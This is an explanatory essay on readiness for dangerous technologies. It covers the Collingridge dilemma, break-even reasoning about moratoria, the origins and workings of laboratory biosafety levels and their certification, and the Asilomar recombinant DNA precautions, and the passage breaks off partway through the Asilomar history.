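# Preparing institutions for dangerous technologies: what biosafety levels, gain-of-function oversight and nuclear safeguards show

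## What does it mean to be ready for a technology before it arrives?

Some technologies, such as nuclear fission and laboratory work on dangerous microbes, can kill a great many people through a single accident or deliberate misuse. Since the middle of the twentieth century, governments, scientists and companies have built institutions to control them. These include graded rules for laboratories that handle infectious agents, committees that review risky experiments, international inspectors who account for plutonium, and emergency plans for accidental releases. A few of these arrangements existed before anyone was able to do what they were meant to control, but most came afterwards, some only after people had died.

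Being ready for a technology means having the rules, equipment, trained people and legal powers in place when the capability appears. This does not require an exact forecast, just as a fire brigade can be ready without knowing which house will burn. But fire brigades can draw on centuries of experience with fires, and most of the difficulty in preparing for a new technology comes from having no such record.

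### Four tasks that go under one name

People who talk about "controlling" a dangerous technology may mean any of four jobs.

Containment uses physical, biological or procedural barriers to keep a hazardous thing away from people and the environment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* (Beeckman and Rüdelsheim, 2020) traces the idea in microbiology to Robert Koch, the nineteenth-century bacteriologist, who handled cultures inside a glazed tabletop box with oilcloth sleeves over its two openings.

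Someone also has to decide which work may go ahead at all, however good the containment. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to observe a moratorium, an agreed or ordered pause, on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) until a conference had assessed the risks.

Verification means checking that others keep the rules they have accepted. For example, under a system called safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that a country's declared nuclear material is still in peaceful use.

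Planning for failure starts by assuming that the barriers, decisions or checks have already gone wrong. For example, an evacuation plan for the towns around a reactor specifies who will give the order and where the buses will go.

An institution can do one of these jobs well and another not at all. A laboratory may never leak a microbe and still publish a method that somebody later uses as a weapon. Beeckman and Rüdelsheim call this concern "dual use", the misuse of knowledge that researchers gained in good faith. A moratorium restrains the people who agree to it but provides no way to detect who is ignoring it. And a containment failure need not become a mass poisoning if the last job is done well. After the 2011 reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, evacuation kept public radiation doses so low that projected radiation deaths round to zero, according to Edward Parson, a professor of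 environmental law, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. However, the evacuation itself led to deaths among ill and elderly people.

Even specialists mix up biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety covers the practices, equipment and buildings that prevent accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Biosecurity is the protection of those agents, and of related information, against theft, misuse and deliberate release. The US National Research Council's version, which Beeckman and Rüdelsheim repeat, is that biosafety protects people from bad bugs while biosecurity protects bugs from bad people. A ventilated cabinet shields a technician from an infectious mist but doesn't stop the technician from stealing a vial. A locked freezer helps prevent theft but doesn't protect people who are handling the samples. Many laboratories still run both through a single programme,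 since both aim to keep the material inside. The word biosecurity also has other uses, and farmers, for example, usually use it to mean keeping out pests and animal diseases.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Doing all four jobs early is the obvious advice, but it is hard to follow. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument: to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology. Collingridge claimed that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In the early years the technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to justify changing it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus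 and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed or used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later people could measure the pollution, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

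Collingridge did not conclude that control is hopeless, but he had little faith in better forecasting. He advised decision-makers to choose options whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. By that standard, the worst options have long lead times, large units and high capital costs, and depend on specialised infrastructure. Croy objects that staying correctable costs money, and that the right amount to spend depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. If smog was unforeseeable in 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring for it.

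For dangerous technologies, the advice has a further weakness, because it assumes that society will survive the first mistake in good enough shape to learn from it. That is reasonable for a badly designed housing estate but a poor assumption for a virus that spreads between people. The advice does favour caution in one respect, since a government can quickly lift a moratorium but cannot reverse an epidemic.

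*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) points out that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". Parson raises a more damaging objection to the dilemma's generality, which is that a new technology need not bring unknown risks. A factory may use a new process and still emit a pollutant that chemists have understood for fifty years. According to Parson, most of the successes in environmental and safety regulation since the 1970s have dealt with known risks of this sort. Regulators acted late, and millions of dirty cars reached the road before anyone cleaned them up, but they did eventually bring these risks under control.

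Parson identifies two other cases that avoid the dilemma. In nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers cannot fully analyse how a rare accident would unfold, but a limited number of competent organisations run the systems, hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle, and designers can add redundant layers of protection without knowing which layer will matter. Scientific research is even easier to restrain, because public agencies fund much of it and the researchers know one another. Parson considers the dilemma most severe where the harm works through a mechanism nobody had thought of, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, then thought harmless, destroy the ozone layer. It also arises where the danger depends on what people choose to do with a versatile tool, or where the technology is so diffuse that regulators cannot define its boundaries. Parson's examples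 of diffuse technologies include synthetic biology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

The objection shows that the dilemma does not always hold. It is less convincing as a claim that institutions have managed extreme risks well. Parson admits that when research might in theory have ended in catastrophe, the absence of one could be due to good management or luck. Still, the distinction between a new technology and a new kind of harm is useful for what follows. Physicists knew early what plutonium could do, and microbiologists knew that the organisms they studied could infect them, but neither group knew how likely those harms were.

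### What a delay has to buy

A small calculation shows why the probability matters so much. Suppose that holding back a technology for two years costs 1 unit a year in lost benefits, and that the disaster people fear would cost 1,000 units. The delay costs 2 units. Its expected benefit is 1,000 units multiplied by the amount by which it lowers the chance of the disaster. The two are equal when that amount is 2/1,000, or 0.2 percentage points. In general, a delay of T years at a cost of c a year, set against a harm H, is worth its price only if

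Δp × H > c × T

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of harm. A delay that brings the chance down from 1% to 0.7% is worth 3 units and costs 2, so it pays. One that brings it from 1% to 0.9% is worth 1 unit and does not.

Whether delaying a technology is worthwhile depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, rather than on how high the risk is. If a technology carries a 10% chance of disaster and would carry the same 10% after a two-year pause, the pause only postpones the possible disaster. To reduce the risk, institutions have to use the time for work such as running tests, improving barriers and training inspectors. The reduction needed also depends on the size of the harm. If the delay itself causes a loss of 2 units, it must cut the risk of a 100-unit harm by more than 2 percentage points, but the risk of a 100,000-unit harm by only more than 0.002 points. People who agree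 about the odds can therefore still disagree about a moratorium because they expect different amounts of harm.

Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends what economists and regulators call break-even analysis for cases where officials cannot put a number on a rule's benefits. They work out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the cost, then ask whether benefits that large are believable. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, gives the example of a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The benefits that the US Department of Transportation could price fell short of the costs by at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. The department went ahead because of benefits it could not price, including sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children. In a break-even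 analysis, officials would ask whether those benefits are worth the missing $200 million.

With a new technology, the question is just as definite but much harder to answer. The simplest evidence is a run of trials in which nothing goes wrong. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing the harms of medical treatments, gives a rule for such runs: after n trials without a bad event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of one per trial is about 3/n. (If the chance per trial were 3/n, a clean run of n trials would happen only about 5% of the time.) Getting that limit down to 0.2% therefore takes 1,500 trials without harm, and a technology that does not exist yet has had none. Even 1,500 clean trials would not supply the figure that the calculation needs, which is the difference between two probabilities, one with the delay and one without it, because only one of those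 two cases ever happens.

Engineers try to make up for a lack of experience with calculation. They list the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each pump or valve fails, and combine the figures. The physicist Alvin Weinberg explained in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) why the results are hard to verify. Calculations of the time put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking this directly would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and no one can prove that the list of failures is complete.

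A major US study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at a median of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Weinberg later noted in *Science and Its Limits* (1986) that the melt at Three Mile Island came after only about 700 reactor-years. If the median had been right, the chance of a melt within that time was about 3.4%. This does not refute the study, because the damaged reactor differed from the ones it covered and its director allowed for an error of a factor of ten either way. A rate ten times the median raises the chance to about 30%. But evidence about the true rate accumulated slowly, and after another 1,500 reactor-years without a melt, Weinberg could say with only 78% confidence that it was below 1 in 1,000.

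The calculation may also be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) observe that an expert's figure for a catastrophe is really the probability of the catastrophe *if the expert's argument is sound*. Suppose, for illustration, that an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-fifty chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is one in ten. The possible mistake alone contributes 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 percentage points, which equals the entire break-even margin, and the one-in-a-billion estimate adds almost nothing to that.

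The threshold can still help. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, separates cases where people can put bounds on the unknown from cases where they cannot. If every competent adviser thinks a two-year delay would cut the risk by between 0.5 and 5 percentage points, the delay is worth it wherever in that range the truth lies. If their estimates run from 0.001 to 5, break-even analysis gives no answer. Waiting for better information is sometimes right. The US government replaced its 2003 guidance for federal agencies in 2023, but *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that the earlier version has been back in force since February 2025. The 2003 guidance lets agencies defer a decision for further study but warns that delay has drawbacks too. As Sunstein says, judging whether the delay is worth those drawbacks takes the information that is missing.

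### When the precautions came

Institutions have had to act without the number, and they have acted at very different moments.

| When the precautions came | Case | Capability or disaster | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the capability | Quarantine for Moon landings | 1969 | from 1966 |
| Before the capability | Safety review of the Brookhaven particle collider | 2000 | 1999 |
| After the capability, before a disaster | Recombinant DNA rules | 1972 | 1974–1976 |
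| After the capability, before a disaster | Nuclear safeguards | 1945 | from 1957 |
| After the capability, before a disaster | Pauses on gain-of-function research (here, work that could make influenza viruses more dangerous) | 2011 | 2012, 2014 |
| After a disaster | Laboratory biosafety levels | infections from the late 1800s | 1984 |
| After a disaster | US submarine safety programme | 1963 | 1963 |
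| After a disaster | Safety culture in nuclear power | 1979, 1986 | from 1979 |

Two of these placements are debatable. Nuclear safeguards came after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they are in the middle group because they are meant to detect the diversion of material from peaceful use, which is a different event from the bombings. The other placement is debatable because laboratory infections were a long series of small disasters rather than a single one.

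The technologies in the top two rows were both enormous, expensive and slow to build, all traits that Collingridge warned against. But the years of construction gave reviewers time to work before anything could go wrong. Parson notes that no moratorium was needed in the collider debates, because only two machines in the world could run the experiments in question and both were still being built.

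## How do the four laboratory biosafety levels work?

A biosafety level is a set of laboratory practices, safety equipment and building features for work with microbes. There are four, from BSL-1, which a school laboratory can meet, to BSL-4, where staff wear air-supplied suits or reach into sealed cabinets through built-in gloves. The levels cover how to contain an organism but not whether to work with it in the first place.

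The US government published the four levels in 1984, long after people began catching diseases in laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) dates the first laboratory accident in the literature to 1893, when a researcher inoculated himself with tetanus.

### From a weapons programme to a manual

Much of modern biosafety comes from Camp Detrick in Maryland, where the US Army set up biological weapons laboratories in 1943. Staff there grew the bacteria that cause anthrax, tularaemia and brucellosis, and often caught these diseases. The National Research Council's *Comparative Evaluation of Procedures and Regulations for Biocontainment Facilities* (2010) lists 128 infections at the site in the 1940s. Arnold Wedum, the site's director of industrial health and safety, had his staff investigate accidents and test which everyday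 procedures released microbes.

In one accident, someone dropped a glass culture dish and five people were infected with tularaemia, two of whom became ill. *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, by Barbeito and Kruse, describes how the safety staff re-enacted the accident by dropping 20 glass dishes of a stand-in bacterium. Air samplers picked up the bacterium 70 feet away in a hallway, and spraying the broken dishes with disinfectant threw more of it into the air. Plastic dishes released less when they fell. Detrick therefore switched to plastic, and staff began covering spills with towels soaked in disinfectant.

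Detrick also developed the Class III cabinet, a gastight box with rubber gloves fixed into its walls. In 1954 the Blickman Company installed a large version there, with two storeys joined by small lifts. It held incubators, a refrigerator, animals and autoclaves (steam sterilisers), and its outgoing air passed through a filter and then an incinerator. Engineers struggled to make the cabinet leak-tight, and its gloves tended to leak near the rolled edge.

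It is hard to tell how much these measures achieved. The council's count of infections rose to 205 in the 1950s, after the first cabinets had come into use, but the council gives no staff numbers, so we can't calculate an infection rate. In 1960 Detrick's safety staff reported a significant fall in illness and credited improved experimental vaccines. The council instead credits better practices, equipment and engineering for the long decline that followed. Vaccines, cabinets and new working habits all arrived within a few years of one another, so the counts don't show how much each contributed.

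Laboratories outside the Army had the same problem. Two American microbiologists, Sulkin and Pike, surveyed 5,000 laboratories and in 1951 reported 1,342 infections, only a third of which had been published. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) notes that only 16% of these infections followed a documented accident. Most of those accidents involved a needle and syringe or mouth pipetting, in which a worker sucks liquid up a tube. By 1976 Pike had collected 3,921 cases, and still fewer than a fifth followed a known accident.

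Most of the other patients were known only to have worked with the organism. They may well have breathed in an aerosol, a mist of particles too fine to notice, though nobody confirmed it. This suspicion explains much about the higher biosafety levels. If ordinary pipetting and centrifuging can infect people without any visible accident, telling staff to be careful is not enough, and the laboratory needs barriers that work all the time.

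On 18 April 1955, 14 people from the Army's three biological weapons sites met at Detrick to discuss safety. Attendees needed a secret clearance. The meetings became regular, and by 1964 the organisers had dropped classified papers, which allowed two civilian health agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and what is now the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), to send staff. The group grew into the American Biological Safety Association, founded in 1984.

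Meanwhile, CDC had published a booklet that sorted microbes into four classes by hazard. Laboratories had used it as a general reference since 1969, and the council's 2010 review describes the 1974 edition as one of the first efforts to codify biosafety. NIH's 1976 rules for recombinant DNA defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. CDC and NIH drew on both schemes to write *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the manual that has set out the four biosafety levels since 1984.

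### What each level adds

Each level includes the rules of the levels below it, so people in a BSL-3 laboratory also follow the BSL-1 rules about washing their hands and not eating at the bench.

| Level | Typical agents | Practices | Protective equipment | Building features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | *Bacillus subtilis* and other microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | Hand-washing, daily cleaning of work surfaces, no food or mouth pipetting | Laboratory coat; work on an open bench | Ordinary room with a sink and easily cleaned surfaces |
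| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | BSL-1 plus training with pathogens, restricted access during work, biohazard sign | Coat and gloves; safety cabinet for steps that may cause splashes or aerosols | Conventional laboratory, away from public areas |
| BSL-3 | The bacteria that cause tuberculosis and Q fever | BSL-2 plus controlled access, medical surveillance, no open-bench work | Cabinet or similar device for all infectious material; respirator as needed | Two sets of self-closing doors, inward airflow, no recirculation of exhaust air |
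| BSL-4 | Ebola, Marburg and Lassa viruses | BSL-3 plus a change of clothes on entry, a shower on exit, decontamination of everything that leaves | Class III cabinet, or an air-supplied suit with an open-fronted cabinet | Separate building or isolated zone, its own air system, exhaust through two filters, treatment of liquid waste |

Biosafety specialists divide containment hardware into primary and secondary barriers. Primary barriers, such as cabinets, sealed centrifuge cups and gloves, protect the people in the room. Secondary barriers are part of the building and protect people outside the room if something gets past the primary barriers. The early manual calls strict adherence to standard practices the most important element of containment, ahead of both kinds of barrier.

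The most common primary barrier is the open-fronted safety cabinet. A Class I cabinet draws room air in past the worker's arms and filters it on the way out. A Class II cabinet also blows filtered air down over the work to protect the samples from contamination. In the second part of *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, Kruse and Barbeito describe tests in which more microbes escaped from a Class I cabinet when people moved about the room, doors opened or the inflow weakened. The air had to move inward at 75 feet per minute or more to keep the microbes in.

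The same principle applies to the building on a larger scale. Fans extract more air from a BSL-3 laboratory than they supply, which keeps the pressure slightly lower than in the corridor, so air flows in when someone opens a door. If an extraction fan stops while the supply fan keeps running, the pressure rises and pushes air out of the laboratory. The 2007 edition of the US manual added a requirement that the airflow must not reverse when equipment fails. A BSL-4 suit, by contrast, is kept at a higher pressure than the room, so if it tears, clean air blows outward.

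BSL-3 laboratories do not always filter their exhaust. Garbuglia and colleagues list filtration as a standard feature, but the University of Cincinnati's *Additional BSL-3 Requirements* describes the filters as optional. At BSL-4, the US manual requires two filters, one after the other.

### How much protection two filters give

Laboratories use high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, which are pleated sheets of glass fibre. The design goes back to the 1940s, when US Army scientists studied filter paper from captured German gas masks. Wilhelmsen and Hawley's *Biosafety*, a chapter of a US Army medical textbook, explains that very small particles drift into the fibres and larger ones collide with them. Particles in between, about 0.3 micrometres across, are the hardest to catch, and the filter must stop at least 99.97% of them.

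If a second filter performs equally well on whatever gets through the first, the share that passes both is

0.0003 × 0.0003 = 0.00000009

or 9 in 100 million. Of a billion particles, 300,000 would get past the first filter and 90 past the second.

The multiplication is valid only if the two filters fail independently. Particle size is not much of a problem, because the 0.03% figure is already for the size that filters catch least well. Faulty installation is a bigger worry, because a filter's rating doesn't account for air that leaks around it. Kruse and Barbeito report that when one engineer examined 47 cabinets from seven manufacturers in about 1971, he found 13 leaks through the filters and 26 around their frames.

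Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same crew has seated both filters badly, and that a tenth of the air then leaks round each. In that case 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the particles pass both. Averaged over good and bad installations, the share that escapes is

(1 − q) × p² + q × b²

where p is the share that passes a sound filter (0.0003), q is the chance of the shared fault (0.001) and b is the share that leaks round a badly seated filter (0.1). The result is about 1 in 100,000, more than 100 times the figure for independent filters. In the faulty building itself, 10 million of the billion particles get out instead of 90. Buying better filters would barely help, since almost the whole total comes from the second term. The laboratory would do better to test each filter after installation and to keep testing.

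Laboratories have not always tested their biological safety cabinets. A 1977 survey of 28 Class II cabinets at the University of North Carolina found that only three had been tested since their installation five years earlier. It also found leaks in 64% of the filters that clean the air blown over the work and in 25% of the exhaust filters.

Two barriers also failed together at Plum Island, a US government animal disease laboratory off Long Island, where foot-and-mouth virus escaped in 1978 and infected cattle elsewhere on the island. In the third part of their history, Kruse and Barbeito report that investigators found the pressure in a high-containment laboratory had changed from negative to positive, and that its filters leaked around their gaskets. Each barrier should have been a backup for the other. Investigators also suspected that liquid had seeped under a temporary partition. Nobody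 showed that a single lapse caused the pressure and filter faults, but a maintenance programme that misses one is more likely to miss the other.

Operators now try to catch such faults by checking a building before work begins and again later. Iowa State University's *Biosafety Manual*, for example, requires staff to verify a BSL-3 laboratory before it opens, to test it every year and after any significant change, and to have its exhaust filters certified annually.

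### From risk group to biosafety level

Biosafety levels apply to laboratories and the work done in them, while organisms are classified into risk groups. People often say that a laboratory works with "a Level 3 organism", which Lab Manager, a trade magazine, calls a category error. Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease, for which treatment may exist, but pose a low risk to the wider community. Risk Group 4 agents pose a high risk to both the individual and the community, and there is usually no treatment.

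Wilhelmsen and Hawley give the anthrax bacterium as an example of Risk Group 2. It is in this group because doctors have effective drugs and a vaccine, and the disease seldom passes from person to person, even though armies developed the bacterium as a weapon and it kills 5–20% of people with untreated skin infections.

The next step is a risk assessment, which identifies what could go wrong in the planned work. In 1966 Wedum proposed four indicators: how many laboratory infections the organism had caused, how small a dose infects a person, whether infected animals pass it to cagemates, and whether they shed it in urine or faeces. Wilhelmsen and Hawley keep the first two, replace the last two with a broader indicator, the extent to which infected animals transmit the disease, and add the death rate, the available vaccines and treatments, the organism's stability and the worker's likely exposure.

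Anthrax is less infectious by inhalation than some other diseases. Its infectious dose is around 1,300 organisms, compared with about 10 for tularaemia and 1 for Q fever, although Wilhelmsen and Hawley warn that nobody can give exact human doses. But anthrax spores withstand drying and many disinfectants, so a spill can stay dangerous for a long time.

The bacterium is in Risk Group 2, but the biosafety level it requires depends on the procedure. BSL-2 is enough for a hospital technician with a patient's blood sample, who handles few bacteria, mostly in liquid, and mainly risks infection through cuts and broken skin. A researcher who grows large, concentrated cultures, or does something likely to throw spores into the air, needs BSL-3.

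A pathogen can also be handled at a biosafety level lower than its risk group. HIV is in Risk Group 3 under NIH's scheme, but hospitals routinely test blood for it at BSL-2 because the virus does not spread through the air and the technician is not growing it. Some laboratories combine features of two levels. Under Florida State University's safety guidance, laboratories can use a BSL-2 room for some routine diagnostic work that would normally call for BSL-3, provided that air flows into the room, the exhaust goes outdoors and the laboratory meets further conditions.

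Earlier editions of the World Health Organization (WHO) laboratory biosafety manual classified both agents and laboratories on scales of 1 to 4. In a draft of the 2020 edition, WHO explained that this had led to a misconception that an agent's risk group "directly corresponds to the biosafety level of a laboratory". The actual risk also depends on the procedure and on how competent the staff are.

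The 2020 manual therefore starts with core requirements for every laboratory. It adds heightened control measures where a risk assessment calls for them, and keeps maximum containment measures for the most dangerous work. A clinic that only needs a good safety cabinet no longer has to rebuild its ventilation to meet the requirements of a numbered level. But the new approach is harder to inspect. An inspector can see whether a laboratory has two sets of doors, but needs expertise, and probably some confidence, to tell its director that the risk assessment is wrong.

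The US kept its four levels, but the difference in method is smaller than it looks. The foreword to CDC's current manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, describes "protocol-driven risk assessment" as the manual's core principle. The level the manual recommends for an organism is a starting point that a laboratory can raise or lower.

### Who decides, and what the law requires

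The scientist in charge of a project, whom US institutions call the principal investigator, normally makes the first assessment and proposes a level. A biosafety officer, a specialist employed by the institution, checks the assessment. Many projects then go to an institutional biosafety committee, which can approve the work, ask for changes or refuse. At Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory in California, the investigator enters the planned work in an online system, and the biosafety office sends it to the committee, the biosafety officer or both. The investigator must resolve their comments before the work can begin, and then make sure the workers have the necessary training and the agreed controls are in place.

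The early US manual made the laboratory director "directly and primarily responsible" for safe operation. By the fifth edition, the chapter *Biological Risk Assessment* described responsibility as shared among directors, investigators, biosafety committees, animal care committees, safety professionals and veterinarians. This means other people review the investigator's judgement, though they usually work for the same institution. When the National Research Council reviewed the Army's infectious disease institute at Detrick in 2010, the institute's biosafety committee included its own scientists, a representative of the Army health clinic and one virologist from outside. Such a committee knows the building and its staff well, but it is less independent than an external regulator would be.

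These committees rely on CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. CDC describes the sixth edition as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document". According to the fifth edition (2009), however, legislation had made compliance mandatory in some circumstances.

The most important legal route is the select agent regulations, which cover a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins, including anthrax. Laboratories need federal permission to hold anything on the list, and the council's review found that CDC used the manual as its basis for granting permission. The Army had gone further and ordered its laboratories to follow the latest edition. Workplace safety law requires employers to write a plan for controlling exposure to infected blood, and some states, including New York, set standards for clinical laboratories. Institutions that take NIH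 money for recombinant DNA research must follow the NIH Guidelines on that research. A private laboratory that works with an unlisted microbe and takes no federal money can fall outside most of these rules, even if the microbe is dangerous.

### Counting and certifying the laboratories

Nobody knows exactly how many BSL-4 laboratories exist, because there is no complete international register. Garbuglia and colleagues found three figures: 110 laboratories in 34 countries according to a 2025 mapping study, 69 in 27 countries according to the Global BioLabs project at King's College London in 2023, and 43 according to WHO. The figure of 69 includes laboratories under construction. BSL-3 laboratories are far more common. The 2025 study found 3,515 in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States.

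Even within one country, counts of BSL-4 laboratories have differed. For 2008, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, listed 12 in the US, while the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported five. Excluding the three under construction and the two whose status the federation could not confirm leaves seven, still two more than the accountability office reported.

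Certification verifies that a laboratory meets defined requirements. For BSL-3, inspectors commonly measure air pressure and the direction of airflow, test the cabinets and alarms, and check the training and maintenance records. A BSL-4 inspection adds tests of the sealed walls, the emergency power and how the ventilation behaves when parts of it fail. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, no internationally harmonised certification scheme exists for either level. Canada and the Philippines require laboratories to renew their licences every year and Australia every three years, while Germany and England issue permanent ones. The review did not examine each country's law in detail or consult national authorities, so some of these details may be out of date.

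The closest thing to a common standard is ISO 35001, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2019. It covers how laboratories manage biological risk, and requires them to keep a register of incidents, train staff continuously, maintain critical equipment and review procedures whenever a new pathogen arrives. Few laboratories have adopted it. They generally don't need certification to get a licence, and some European countries have no body accredited to carry out the audit.

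A laboratory could pass such an audit and still handle a virus very differently from a certified laboratory in another country. WHO and CDC both place the tick-borne Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus in Risk Group 4. For diagnostic work with it, France, Germany, Italy and the UK recommend BSL-4, the United States and South Africa allow BSL-3, and Bulgaria, Turkey and Serbia recommend BSL-2. Some variation can be reasonable, because laboratories can often inactivate a sample before testing it so that it needs less containment, though they can't do this when they need to grow live virus.

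Garbuglia and colleagues suggest an independent international body, similar in concept to the IAEA, that would assess buildings, the work done in them and maintenance funding. It could establish how many BSL-4 laboratories there are and find leaking filters that local staff had missed. To do more, it would need rules that governments had agreed on. Today, diagnostic laboratories in Italy, South Africa and Serbia could be handling the same virus at three different biosafety levels, because each follows its own country's recommendations.

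## Did the Asilomar scientists get the precautions right?

The four biosafety levels drew on decades of infections with known microbes. Molecular biologists had no such record in the early 1970s, when they learned to make new organisms by joining DNA from different species. They put off some experiments, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and agreed on precautions that the US government soon turned into rules. The new organisms proved far less dangerous than many of the scientists had feared. People have argued ever since about whether the scientists overreacted and whether they were the right people to decide.

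### The experiment that Berg stopped

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, began work on putting genes from SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. Bacteria copy their DNA when they divide, so they would copy the viral genes too. Mertz and her supervisor, the biochemist Paul Berg, could then study how those genes cause cancer.

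*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz explained the plan at a summer course in 1971 and alarmed the organiser, Robert Pollack. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that if the altered bacteria escaped and thrived there, they might spread a cancer gene through the population. He contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop.

Berg at first saw no real danger. Mertz, who was already uneasy about genetic engineering, told him she would not continue, and that winter Berg suspended the whole line of work. By then another member of the lab had joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, but nobody put the hybrid into a living cell. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to make such hybrids. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had tried hers in bacteria, she said she had sterilised them in an autoclave.

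Berg also had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill. The result had nothing to do with recombinant DNA, but it suggested that ordinary laboratory habits might not contain something more dangerous.

In January 1973 Berg and others held a first, smaller conference at Asilomar on the hazards of tumour viruses. Some participants thought the caution had already gone too far. Francis Black of Yale argued that even five or ten deaths could be few compared with the lives the research might save.

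### A moratorium without inspectors

The worry spread in June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. Each plasmid had a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. The method was simple enough for many laboratories to use. Attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the letter in *Science* that September. They warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

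The Academy asked Berg to form a committee. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, list the four recommendations that it published in July 1974:

- Scientists everywhere should voluntarily put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards better. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into plasmids or bacterial viruses.
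- They should weigh carefully any plan to join other animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses.
- NIH should set up a committee to study the hazards experimentally and write guidelines.
- Scientists from all over the world should meet to discuss how to handle the risks.

The moratorium in the first recommendation was narrow. In 1973 Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had put frog genes into bacteria, and under these terms they could have repeated the experiment after careful thought.

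*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone kept to the moratorium, even though it had no inspectors or penalties. This is less surprising given that the signatories included many of the best-known molecular biologists, the field was only a few years old, and the pause lasted just seven months and left researchers plenty of other experiments to do.

Restraint still disadvantaged the scientists who adopted it first. While Berg's laboratory held back from work with tumour viruses, Cohen and Boyer worked with bacterial plasmids and took the lead. Some people in Europe doubted the Americans' motives. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, recalled hearing that the Americans had collected the first interesting results and were now trying to stop everyone else from using the technique.

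### Matching the barrier to the risk

The conference opened on 24 February 1975. The organisers' closing statement set out the principles that researchers should treat containment as an essential part of experimental design and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement also sorted experiments into four classes.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
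|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Also no mouth pipetting, restricted access, safety cabinets for steps that produce aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Also gloves, lower air pressure in the room, a weakened host organism |
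| High | Work that might produce a severe pathogen or seriously disrupt the environment | Also airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of exhaust air |

The statement ruled out a few experiments for the time being, even in the best laboratories. These included work with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and cultures of more than 10 litres of organisms that might make something harmful.

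The second principle required an estimate of risk, and nobody had a good way to make one. Grace describes a debate that relied on intuition and invented scenarios. Some participants imagined gut bacteria that could digest cellulose, the main component of plant fibre. The bacteriologist Bernard Davis reasoned from natural selection that the new organisms would compete badly and so pose no risk to the public. The working groups rated animal DNA the most hazardous because many scientists believed that animal cells carried dormant cancer viruses. These were serious arguments, but no experiment had yet tested them.

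Biological containment could make some of this ignorance matter less. At the meeting, the Cambridge molecular biologist Sydney Brenner pressed for disabling the host bacterium so that it would die if it escaped the laboratory, whatever the effects of its new genes. NIH's standard for such hosts was that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the recombinant DNA going under conditions meant to imitate the natural environment.

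The best-known strain to meet the standard was χ1776, which Roy Curtiss built at the University of Alabama. It could not make part of its cell wall without a nutrient scarce in the gut, and bile killed it.

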